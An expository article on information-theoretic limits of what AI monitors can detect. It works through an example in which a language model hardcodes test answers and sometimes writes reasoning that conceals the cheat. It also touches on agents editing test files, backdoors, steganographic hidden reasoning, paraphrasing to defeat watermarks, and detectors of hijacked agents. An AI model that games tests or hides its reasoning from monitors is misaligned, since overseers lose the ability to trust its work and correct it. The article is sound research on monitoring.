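# Information-theoretic limits on what an AI monitor can detect from its inputs

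## What does a monitor see, and what is a ceiling on detection?

An AI monitor is a person or program that reads evidence about an AI system's behaviour and judges whether something is wrong. The evidence may be the system's final actions, the reasoning it wrote beforehand, the numbers inside its network, or the state it left a computer in. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, as the evaluation group METR notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). However skilled it is, a monitor cannot detect what its evidence does not reveal. The detection ceiling is the best detection any monitor could achieve from given evidence on a given mix of cases. Most of the tools for bounding this ceiling come from information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another.

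In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short Python problems, each with two visible unit tests and a hidden third, and rewarded it when its code passed the visible two. One problem asks for a function that finds whole numbers x and y satisfying ax + by = n. The first visible test uses a = 2, b = 3, n = 7, where the expected answer is x = 2, y = 1. The second uses a = 4, b = 2, n = 7, which has no solution. A genuine solution would compute the answer, for instance with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard procedure for such equations. The model instead wrote two if-statements that return the expected answers for those two inputs and do nothing else, so its code passes both visible tests and fails the hidden one. Programmers call this hardcoding. It is a simple form of reward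 hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task. The monitor has to distinguish such code from a genuine solution.

### The evidence and the attribute

An overseer could give the monitor up to five things:

- X, the prompt: the problem and its two visible tests.
- Z, the chain of thought: the reasoning text the model writes before its answer.
- L, the activations: the numbers the network computes internally while it produces text.
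- O, the output: here the submitted code, and for an agent its actions.
- E, the environment state: what is true of the files, logs and accounts the system acts on, whatever its transcript contains.

Each of these is an input channel, and the same cheat can be visible in one and not in another. Anwar and colleagues show two attempts at the equation problem in which the model submitted identical hardcoded code. It wrote "let's just hardcode the solutions for these specific cases" before the first, but before the second it described the Euclidean algorithm and never mentioned hardcoding. Their monitor, a language model that read the prompt and the reasoning but not the code, caught only the first attempt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sorts the reasoning that accompanies cheating code into text that acknowledges the cheat, text that hides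 it, and text that describes the mechanism but presents it as something legitimate, such as an anti-tampering fixture.

The cheat is obvious in a few lines of Python, but agents now write more code than anyone can review. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, with reference solutions of up to about 110,000 lines. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Other cheats may not appear in the submitted program. In the experiments of *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an agent could open the file of test cases and copy the expected answers, or edit the test files. The researchers ran a separate audit for such edits, since a changed test file is a fact about E.

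The monitor tries to detect an attribute, Y. In this example, Y = 1 if the code returns stored answers to the visible tests instead of computing them, and Y = 0 otherwise. Papers define hacking differently. Anwar and colleagues count any code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden one, which includes an honest program with a bug. Zhao and colleagues likewise measure hacking by the gap between visible and held-out pass rates. *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, says that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", and its monitor looks for values copied from the tests. *hacktrace* (2026) counts attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed. A monitor with the same inputs may face a high ceiling under one definition of Y and a low one under another, because a failed attempt to cheat can look like any other failure in the test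 results but be obvious in the reasoning.

The monitor may have passed the earlier attempt because the reasoning held no trace of the coming cheat, in which case no reader of it could have done better. Or the reasoning may have held a trace, such as a vague plan, that this particular monitor missed. Even a monitor that does well in tests may do worse in use, because people tested it on short Python problems and will use it on agents that write operating systems. These possibilities raise three separate questions: whether the inputs contain the answer, whether this monitor can extract it, and whether the test cases resemble the cases to come. The ceiling concerns only the first. It applies regardless of the monitor's computing power or training, and the limits those impose need separate treatment.

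### Measuring what the evidence carries

Suppose the model submits 1,000 answers to the equation problem, and the monitor's only input for each answer is whether the chain of thought mentions hardcoding. The counts here are invented.

| | Mentions hardcoding | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded code (Y = 1) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Genuine code (Y = 0) | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

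The 40 genuine solutions in the first column are there because a model can raise the shortcut in order to reject it.

The attribute occurs in 200 of 1,000 cases, so the base rate is 20%. The rule "flag every mention" flags 120 of the 200 bad cases, a true-positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 good cases, a false-positive rate of 5%.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an attribute Y with probabilities p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. With a 20% base rate, H(Y) = 0.722 bits, which is the monitor's uncertainty about the attribute before it sees any reasoning.

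Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left after the monitor sees the evidence. Among the 160 submissions that mention hardcoding, 75% are hacks, which leaves 0.811 bits. That is more than the monitor started with, because a 75% chance of a hack is closer to even than a 20% chance. Among the other 840, 9.5% are hacks, which leaves 0.454 bits. Weighting each group by its share of submissions gives H(Y | Z) = 0.16 × 0.811 + 0.84 × 0.454 = 0.511 bits.

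Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = 0.211 bits, or 0.146 nats (using natural logarithms). All 1,000 submissions answer the same prompt, so this is the information the reasoning adds for a monitor that already knows the prompt. Averaging this calculation over many prompts gives the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X).

A signal that is always the same carries no information. The visible tests come close to this, because every model that Zhao and colleagues tried could pass essentially the whole visible suite on every task. Passing the tests therefore did almost nothing to distinguish systems that worked from systems that only appeared to work.

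The remaining two quantities, KL divergence and total variation distance, compare the rows of the table as probability distributions. Hardcoded submissions split 60/40 between mention and no mention, and genuine ones split 5/95. The KL divergence from one distribution P to another Q is Σ P(z) log₂ [P(z)/Q(z)], the average weight of evidence for P over Q when P is true. The order matters, since the divergence is 1.65 bits with the hardcoded row as P and 1.01 bits with the rows swapped. Mutual information is an average of KL divergences, with the probabilities for Y after each piece of evidence as P and the starting probabilities as Q. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½(|0.60 − 0.05| + |0.40 − 0.95|) = 0.55. It equals the largest gap between true-positive and false-positive rates that any rule using this evidence can achieve. Flagging every mention achieves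 this gap, with rates of 60% and 5%. General inequalities also relate information to error rates, but less directly.

### The Bayes-optimal monitor

The Bayes-optimal monitor is an ideal monitor that uses the true probability of the attribute given its inputs to choose the more likely answer. In the table, it flags submissions that mention hardcoding, because 75% of them are hacks, and passes the rest, because only 9.5% of them are. It is right on 120 + 760 = 880 of the 1,000 submissions.

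No rule does better, and the proof takes only a few lines. The monitor sees just which column a submission falls in, so it has no grounds for treating two submissions in the same column differently. In the first column, flagging is right 120 times and passing is right 40 times. In the second, passing is right 760 times and flagging is right 80 times. A rule that tosses a coin lands somewhere between. The largest total anyone can assemble is the sum of the larger entry in each column, which is what the Bayes-optimal monitor collects. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore 88%. A monitor that knows only the prompt and the base rate would pass everything and score 80%, so the uplift, the gain in best achievable accuracy from adding the new input, is 8 percentage points. (This is the ceiling for one yes-or-no fact about the reasoning. The full text may support a higher one.)

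For real reasoning text nobody has such a table. Anwar and colleagues define the ideal monitor of a chain of thought by an average:

m(Y | X, Z) = E over o ~ π(O | X, Z) of g(Y | X, o)

Here π is the monitored model's true distribution over outputs, and g is a perfect judge of outputs. The formula averages the judge's labels over every program the model might write after this prompt and this reasoning, weighting each program by its probability. The ideal monitor can therefore flag reasoning that sounds innocent. For example, it flags the paragraph about the Euclidean algorithm if the model hardcodes in seven out of ten runs after writing it. A human reader would probably call that unfair, but the ceiling assumes the monitor knows these probabilities, so it can be well above what a sensible reader of the text would achieve.

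The ceiling also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the two rows' percentages stay the same but the base rate falls to 1%. Then 1,000 submissions include 10 hacks, of which 6 mention hardcoding, and about 50 genuine solutions mention it too. The most accurate rule is to flag nothing, which is right 99% of the time. The reasoning still carries information (0.016 bits, out of 0.081 bits of uncertainty), but the uplift in accuracy is zero. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives a more general rule based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence when the attribute is present divided by its probability when the attribute is absent. The rule is to flag when this ratio exceeds the odds against the attribute multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. A mention of hardcoding has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and the odds against a hack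 are 99 to 1, so flagging is worthwhile only if missing a hack is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. That condition may be easy to meet for sabotage, but it may not be for a homework-sized Python exercise.

### Radar receivers and network intruders

This ideal monitor, whose performance is the ceiling on detection, is an old idea known in vision and hearing research as the ideal observer. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best method of deciding, the optimum receiver, for several practical cases. Researchers on vision and hearing later adopted the approach. Landy describes how they calculate how well an ideal observer could do with the photons that reach the retina, then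 compare a person's performance with the ideal observer's to get the person's efficiency.

Computer security supplied the information-theoretic version. An intrusion detection system reads network traffic and raises an alarm when it suspects an attack. Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, wanted a single score that combined the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate. The work appeared in 2006 as *Measuring intrusion detection capability* (2006). Their score is the mutual information between the detector's verdict and the truth, divided by the entropy of the truth:

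C_ID = I(Y; verdict) / H(Y)

The score runs from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. The flag-every-mention rule scores 0.211/0.722 = 0.29. When attacks are rare, the score is sensitive to false alarms because almost all events are normal. With one attack per 100,000 events, a detector that misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of normal events scores 0.14. Cutting only the misses to 1% raises the score to 0.18, while cutting only the false alarms to 1% raises it to 0.31.

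A detector first reduces traffic to features, such as the protocol and port number, and then classifies them. In *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*, the same group, Gu, Fogla and colleagues, proved that C_ID = C_R − L_C, where C_R is the share of the truth that the features carry and L_C is the share that the classifier loses. The loss is never negative, so C_ID can't exceed C_R however good the classifier is. Adding features raises this bound but doesn't guarantee better detection, because the classifier may handle the larger set worse. The argument for a ceiling on AI monitors is the same, with the monitor's inputs in place of the features.

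Their way of calculating C_R needs a correction, though. To simplify the calculation, they sort feature patterns into three bins: those that occur only in normal traffic, those that occur only in attacks, and those that occur in both. In the hardcoding table, both kinds of reasoning occur with both kinds of code, so every pattern would go in the third bin and C_R would be zero. Yet a rule that reads the reasoning recovers 29% of the information. The bound holds for the features themselves, because the classifier sees nothing else, but it fails for the bins because they discard the difference between a 75% suspicion and a 9.5% one.

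### The 2025 call for theory

Gu and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks on the detector itself. Such attacks are hard to leave out when the monitored system is an AI, because it writes much of the evidence. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked researchers for theory that would cover them, through a global fund of over £15 million called the Alignment Project (*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, 2025). In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, which describes one of the fund's research areas, AISI asks for proofs of what can and cannot be detected about AI behaviour. It invites both protocols that provably work and impossibility results, so that researchers can stop spending effort on approaches that are bound to fail.

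One of the two problems the call names is the backdoor, a modification that makes a model behave differently on a particular trigger input. It might be impossible to tell that a backdoor exists before someone presents the trigger. AISI cites a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues. Its undetectability relies on a hard problem from cryptography, and it needs a network with a special algebraic structure. The open question is whether a more general method exists. This kind of barrier limits what anyone can feasibly compute from the evidence, even though the evidence may still contain the answer.

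The other problem is steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. AISI asks how much a model could encode in natural language in theory, and how much in practice, given that cryptographically strong methods usually need deeper circuits than a language model's internal computation provides. It also asks whether defences such as paraphrasing the reasoning have provable bounds. Finally, researchers may be able to get a model to translate its hidden reasoning into plain language sometimes, but with many false positives, where the model confesses to things it is not doing. AISI asks whether these can be filtered out reliably.

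## How does a quantity of information limit detection?

Counting was enough to find the ceiling for the table of 1,000 submissions, because the evidence was a single yes-or-no fact. A full chain of thought can take too many forms to count, but a researcher may still have a summary of the evidence, such as how far apart its distributions are in good and bad cases, or how many bits it carries about the attribute. Several inequalities turn such a summary into a limit on detection. They limit different measures of performance, and an inequality that is nearly exact for balanced test cases can be useless for rare events.

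### The gap between true and false positives

Write P₁ for the distribution of the monitor's inputs in bad cases and P₀ for their distribution in good cases. Any monitor that sees only these inputs has some set A of inputs on which it raises the alarm. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is then P₁(A), and its false-positive rate (FPR) is P₀(A). Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. Hence

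TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

A monitor that sometimes decides at random averages over several such sets, so it can't beat the bound either. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, applies the inequality to software checks and notes that the inequality covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records. If the monitor receives a server log as well as the transcript, P₁ and P₀ become joint distributions over both, and TV may rise.

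In the hardcoding table, where TV is 0.55, the rule "flag every mention" reaches the bound. At other false-positive rates the bound can be very loose. At 1%, for example, the bound on the true-positive rate is 56%, but the best a monitor can do with this evidence is flag a random fifth of the mentions, which catches 12% of the hacks.

The same inequality limits balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of good cases passed, to at most 1/2 + TV/2. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives this limit from the minimum error rate. Even the Bayes-optimal detector errs when the less likely source produced the evidence, so if the two sources are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is half the overlap between their distributions, or (1 − TV)/2.

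Researchers rarely know TV for real text, but *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) constructs cases where it is known exactly. An assistant serves several customers, and a monitor must judge from one reply whether the assistant gave a user their own data or someone else's. When a fair coin decides which of two equally plausible values is the user's own, replies have the same distribution with and without a leak. TV is then 0, so no monitor can beat chance, and all nine language models Xu tested scored about 50%. Xu raised TV by sometimes leaking a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the field reached the bound at every level of TV, but the language models fell well short of it.

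### The area under the ROC curve

Most monitors output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

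At a false-positive rate of f, the curve can be no higher than f + TV, and never higher than 1. This cap is a sloping line from f = 0 to f = 1 − TV, then a flat one. The area under the sloping part is TV(1 − TV) + (1 − TV)²/2, and the area under the flat part is TV. Adding them gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.5, the area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.875. A monitor can reach this limit only if half the bad cases contain something that never occurs in a good case, half the good cases contain something that never occurs in a bad one, and the remaining cases are indistinguishable. Ordinary evidence gives a smaller area. For the hardcoding table, the limit is 0.90 and the true area is 0.775.

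In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied this bound to AI-written text, where the "bad" cases are texts by a language model and the "good" ones are texts by people. They argued that as models imitate human writing better, TV shrinks and even the best possible detector becomes less accurate. Catching 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89. They estimated TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it fell as the model grew. This evidence is fairly weak because, to make the estimate feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups.

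They also showed that a writer can deliberately make the distributions more similar. A detector caught 99.3% of AI passages at a 1% false-positive rate by looking for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's developer plants in its word choices. After another model paraphrased the passages several times, the detector caught 9.7%.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one text. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between the two distributions of whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. Detection is therefore possible whenever the two sources differ at all, and it takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, where TV is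 measured between the distributions of single texts.

That order of magnitude is a worst case. Suppose two kinds of evidence each have a TV of 0.1 per sample. The first is a confession that appears in 10% of bad samples and no good ones, and 30 samples bring its TV to 0.96. The second is a faint stylistic habit that appears in 55% of bad samples and 45% of good ones, and reaching the same TV takes about 400 samples. Chakraborty and colleagues also overstate how tight the area bound is when they write that a likelihood-ratio detector always attains it. Such a detector always attains the largest gap at one threshold, but its area can still fall well below the limit, as the hardcoding table shows.

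Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one concerns distributions that move closer together and the other concerns how far extra evidence helps while some difference remains. But both assume a single known distribution of human writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, drops that assumption, because a university has thousands of writers and usually doesn't know how any one of them writes. Suppose 10% of students write so much like the AI that the TV between their essays and its output is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, which means at least 7.5 false accusations for every 100 honest students. If the university requires a false-positive rate below 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. An AI monitor faces the same problem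 when its good cases come from many kinds of user and task, because the average TV across all of them can be high even when one group's ordinary work closely resembles misbehaviour.

### How many bits does a given accuracy need?

Fano's inequality gives the minimum information needed for any given accuracy. The proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces a second unknown, E, which is 1 if the monitor's guess about Y is wrong and 0 if it is right. It then calculates the joint uncertainty about E and Y, given the evidence Z, in two ways.

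Once Z and Y are known, E is certain, because Z determines the guess. The joint uncertainty is therefore just H(Y | Z). Alternatively, start with E. For a yes-or-no attribute, anyone who knows the guess and whether it is wrong also knows Y, so the joint uncertainty is H(E | Z). This is at most the uncertainty about E without any evidence, which is h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) for a monitor with error rate e. It follows that H(Y | Z) ≤ h(e), or

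I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(e)

When the attribute is balanced, H(Y) is 1 bit. A monitor then needs at least 0.119 bits of information about the attribute to reach 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits to reach 90% and 0.919 bits to reach 99%. Going from 90% to 100% raises the minimum by nearly half a bit, about four times as much as going from guessing (50%) to 70%.

These amounts are necessary but may not be sufficient. For a balanced attribute, evidence that leaves the monitor exactly 90% sure in every case carries 0.531 bits and allows 90% accuracy. Evidence that settles the question in 53.1% of cases and reveals nothing in the other 46.9% also carries 0.531 bits, but the monitor must guess when the evidence reveals nothing, so its accuracy is about 77%. These two cases are the extremes, so the best achievable accuracy with 0.531 bits is between 77% and 90%.

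For attributes with more than two values, the bound has an extra term. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) gives the largest uncertainty compatible with an error rate e as h(e) + e log₂(M − 1), where M is the number of possible values. To name which of 16 equally likely files an agent tampered with, and be right 90% of the time, a monitor needs at least 3.1 of the 4 bits that identify the file.

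*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler version, common in statistics, in which the error rate is at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log M. A yes-or-no attribute has M = 2 possible values, so this bound is never above zero and rules out no error rate. Bounding a monitor's accuracy on a yes-or-no question therefore requires the version with h(e).

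For the hardcoding table, the evidence leaves 0.511 bits of uncertainty. With that much uncertainty, that version implies an error rate of at least 11.4% and an accuracy of at most 88.6%, which is close to the true ceiling of 88%.

### The gain from reading the reasoning

Overseers often want to know the uplift from one more input. For a monitor that already has the prompt and gains the chain of thought, Anwar and colleagues prove that the uplift δ satisfies

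0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in nats. The lower limit holds because a monitor can always ignore the reasoning. The proof of the upper limit has five steps.

1. For a prompt x, the best prompt-only monitor is right with probability max p(y | x), the probability of the likeliest answer. After reading the reasoning z, the best monitor is right with probability max p(y | x, z). The uplift is the average difference between these two maxima.
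2. Let y* be the likeliest answer after reading z. The prompt-only monitor's favourite answer is at least as probable, given only the prompt, as y* is. So the difference between the maxima is at most p(y* | x, z) − p(y* | x).
3. This is at most the sum, over all answers y, of |p(y | x, z) − p(y | x)|. Mathematicians call that sum the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Pinsker's inequality limits the L1 distance to √(2·KL), where KL is the divergence of the probabilities after reading z from those before.
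5. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality). The average of these KL divergences over prompts and reasoning is by definition I(Y; Z | X), which gives the result.

Step 3 is wasteful. Suppose the reasoning raises the probability of a hack from 20% to 75%. The probability of a genuine solution then falls from 80% to 25%, and the L1 distance counts both changes and comes to 1.10. The monitor's chance of being right depends on the probability of one answer, which moved by at most 0.55. In general, the change in the probability of any single event is at most the total variation distance, and that is half the L1 distance. Pinsker's inequality for total variation is TV ≤ √(KL/2), the form in which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies it to AI-written text. With this change to steps 3 and 4, the last step gives

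δ ≤ √(I(Y; Z | X)/2)

This is half the original bound. No smaller constant would be valid for every case, because the new bound is almost exact when the attribute is balanced and the evidence is weak. The next table compares the new bound with Fano's inequality when the attribute is balanced for every prompt, so the prompt-only monitor scores 50%.

| Information from the reasoning | Highest accuracy by Fano | By √(I/2) | By √(2·I) |
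|---|---|---|---|
| 0.119 bits (0.082 nats) | 70% | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) | 90% | 92.9% | over 100% |
| 0.919 bits (0.637 nats) | 99% | over 100% | over 100% |

For a balanced attribute, the original bound rules nothing out above 0.125 nats, and the tighter bound rules nothing out above 0.5 nats. These thresholds are lower for unbalanced attributes. In the hardcoding example, the reasoning carries 0.146 nats, so the original bound allows an uplift of 54 percentage points and the tighter one allows 27. The true uplift is 8 points. Neither bound is informative here, because the prompt-only monitor already scores 80% and the uplift therefore cannot exceed 20 points.

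The bound is most useful when the information is close to zero. If the reasoning carries no information about the attribute beyond what the prompt reveals, the uplift is zero for every monitor. If it carries 0.001 nats, the uplift is at most 2.2 points. A large I does not guarantee any uplift, and neither form of the bound is a reason to expect a real monitor to come close to it.

### Low false-alarm rates and repeated observation

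Accuracy and total variation weight every percentage point of error equally. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, while another catches 99.9% and wrongly flags 10%. For both, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is 89.9 points. If the system handles a million good cases a month, the first monitor raises 1,000 false alarms and the second 100,000.

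KL divergence separates the two. The monitor's verdict is a yes-or-no summary of its inputs, and by the data-processing inequality no summary can be further apart in KL divergence than the inputs themselves. The verdict is "alarm" with probability TPR in bad cases and FPR in good ones, so

TPR·ln(TPR/FPR) + (1 − TPR)·ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)) ≤ KL(P₁‖P₀)

For 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms, the first term is 0.9 × ln 900 = 6.12 and the second is −0.23, so the inputs must supply about 5.9 nats. The monitor with 99.9% detection and 10% false alarms needs only 2.3 nats. Each further tenfold cut in false alarms, at the same 90% detection, requires another 2.1 nats.

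Nats also add up across independent episodes, because the KL divergence for a series of them is the sum of the divergences for each one. A monitor that gets 0.1 nats per episode therefore needs at least 59 episodes to reach 90% detection at a 0.1% false alarm rate. It may need more. For example, if each episode yields a suspicion score that follows a bell curve, and the curve for bad episodes is shifted right by just enough to supply 0.1 nats, the best possible test needs 96 episodes.

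The hardcoding example illustrates the same point with smaller numbers. The model in this example either hardcodes every submission or never does. Checking whether the reasoning mentions hardcoding provides 1.14 nats per submission, so under the bound the monitor needs at least six submissions. It actually needs at least nine, with an alarm if the reasoning mentions hardcoding in four or more of them.

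This assumes that the model is consistently bad or consistently good, which suits a bot account better than an AI agent. Suppose the model hardcodes only one submission in ten. Mentions then appear in 10.5% of its reasoning, against 5% for an honest model. This tenfold drop in cheating cuts the information from each submission by a factor of about 47, to about 0.025 nats, and raises the minimum from 6 submissions to about 240. Even then, the monitor can tell only that the model sometimes cheats, not which submissions to reject.

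The other assumption is that the submissions are independent. If some projects lead even an honest model to discuss hardcoding a lot, fifty submissions from one such project may carry little more information than a handful. An overseer can sometimes do better by choosing what to vary. In Xu's data-leak task, a monitor can rerun the same request with different data in the other customer's account and see whether the reply changes. The monitor misses a leak only if every run draws the same one of four possible values, which has probability 1/4 for two runs and 1/64 for four. The ideal balanced accuracy is then 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. Language models that compared only the requested field scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

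Such quick success depends on replies that don't otherwise vary. Xu shows that if the replies are random and a leak shifts their probabilities by only a small amount ε, the number of reruns must grow as 1/ε², because each rerun contributes a KL divergence of order ε².

The KL bound excludes nothing when some piece of evidence occurs in bad cases and never in good ones, because KL(P₁‖P₀) is then infinite. For example, if a confession accompanies 10% of hacks and no honest work, the KL bound allows any detection rate. The total variation bound is still useful in this case, since it implies that a monitor with no other evidence and no false alarms catches at most 10% of the hacks.

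### Why accuracy misleads for rare events

Most misbehaviour that people want to monitor for is probably rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor that always answers "fine" is right 99.9% of the time, so even an added input that reveals the attribute perfectly can raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The uplift bound, √(I/2), is much looser. Perfect evidence carries 0.0079 nats, which gives a bound of 6.3 points, more than sixty times the true maximum.

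Suppose a monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 1,000 of the million cases it checks are bad. It catches 900 of the bad cases but also flags 9,990 of the good ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are correct. Its accuracy is 99.0%. The monitor that never raises an alarm has a higher accuracy, 99.9%, but most overseers would much rather have the one that catches 900 bad cases.

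The share of alarms that are right is called precision. With a base rate of π,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Precision, expressed as odds, is the odds of misbehaviour before the alarm multiplied by TPR/FPR. That ratio can't exceed the largest likelihood ratio in the evidence. A mention of hardcoding has a likelihood ratio of 12, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, no rule based on that fact alone can have a precision above 1.2%. At the same base rate, the target of 90% detection at 0.1% false alarms, which needs 5.9 nats, yields a precision of 47%.

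Published evaluations increasingly report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but precision depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that watch for agents going rogue. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of rogue cases with 5.6% false positives, which gave a precision of about 60% at the test set's base rate of 8.1%. A pattern-matching monitor caught 86% but also flagged 78% of good cases, for a precision of 8.9%. *StepShield* treats the 8.1% base rate as realistic. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the language model's precision would be 1.7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, uses a base rate of 8%. It takes this figure from the share of user requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that the two rates may differ. Even at that base rate, no model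 it tested reached 70% precision while missing at most 25% of the bad cases.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how misleading a good AUROC can be when attacks are rare. Its detectors read an agent's record of tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken over the agent. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper audits, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one, and 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

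AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including many that no operator would tolerate, so two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the rates an operator would accept. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a publicly released prompt for checking an agent's actions, on two language models. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own rule for raising an alarm, however, the Llama monitor wrongly flagged 17.3% of good sessions and the Claude monitor 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of the Llama monitor's alarms and 32% of the Claude monitor's were for real attacks.

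Precision also depended on the choice of good cases. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, precision at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% when the good cases were all ordinary sessions and 3.9% when they were all hard sessions, built to resemble attacks.

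## Which inputs allow the best detection in principle?

Which inputs allow the best detection in principle depends on the attribute being detected. No input is better than the submitted code for detecting a fact about that code, but the code may not be enough to determine facts about the model's motives or the files on a server.

### The causal model

Anwar and colleagues assume a fixed order of causes. The prompt X leads the model to write the reasoning Z, the two together lead to the output O, and the attribute Y depends only on the prompt and the output:

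X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y

The last step may involve chance, but the reasoning can affect the attribute only through the output, so I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0. Hardcoding fits this model because two identical programs either both return stored answers or both do not, whatever the model wrote beforehand.

An ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the output is at least as accurate as one that reads the prompt and the reasoning. For a given prompt and reasoning, the monitor that reads reasoning has to choose one answer for all the programs that might follow. The monitor that reads outputs can choose the best answer for each program, which is never worse. In the earlier example, the model writes a paragraph about the Euclidean algorithm and then hardcodes in seven runs out of ten. The ideal monitor that reads reasoning is right 70% of the time in this case, while the one that reads outputs is always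 right.

This ranking also holds for measures other than accuracy. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a data-processing inequality for every loss function. If one variable is related to Y only through a second, the best prediction of Y from the second has an expected loss no higher than the best prediction from the first. The ranking is therefore the same for an overseer who considers a missed hack a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

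The steps of the uplift proof also limit the gap between the two monitors:

0 ≤ Acc(X, O) − Acc(X, Z) ≤ √(2·I(Y; O | X, Z))

The information here, I, is what the output adds about the attribute for someone who has already read the reasoning. As with the uplift, the bound can be halved. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), which deals with the value of a further computation before a decision, proves the tighter bound of √(I/2) times the largest possible loss, which is 1 for accuracy.

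In the hardcoding table, a monitor that knows whether the reasoning mentions hardcoding still has 0.511 bits (0.354 nats) of uncertainty, and seeing the code would remove all of it. The true gap in accuracy is 12 percentage points, from 88% to 100%, while the original bound allows 84 and the tighter one 42. A simpler limit for yes-or-no attributes works better here. The error rate of the best guess is never more than half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the gap is at most 26 points.

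Under this causal model, an ideal monitor that has the output gains nothing from also seeing the reasoning. Real monitors may gain a lot, because a plan in English can be much easier to interpret than the program that carries it out. The reasoning also comes first, so a monitor that reads it may be able to stop an action before the model takes it.

### How much the reasoning leaves open

The information in the gap bound cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains, after reading the reasoning, about either the attribute, H(Y | X, Z), or the output, H(O | X, Z). A large gap therefore requires that many outputs are still plausible and that the attribute differs among them. Anwar and colleagues distinguish four regimes on this basis.

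| | Attribute varies little among plausible outputs | Attribute varies a lot among plausible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning nearly fixes the output | Small gap. Example: does the answer contain any code? | Small gap. Example: does the code use a certain library, when the reasoning names the libraries? |
| Reasoning leaves many outputs open | Small gap, because even sketchy reasoning settles a coarse attribute | Large gap. Example: does the code cause a stack overflow? |

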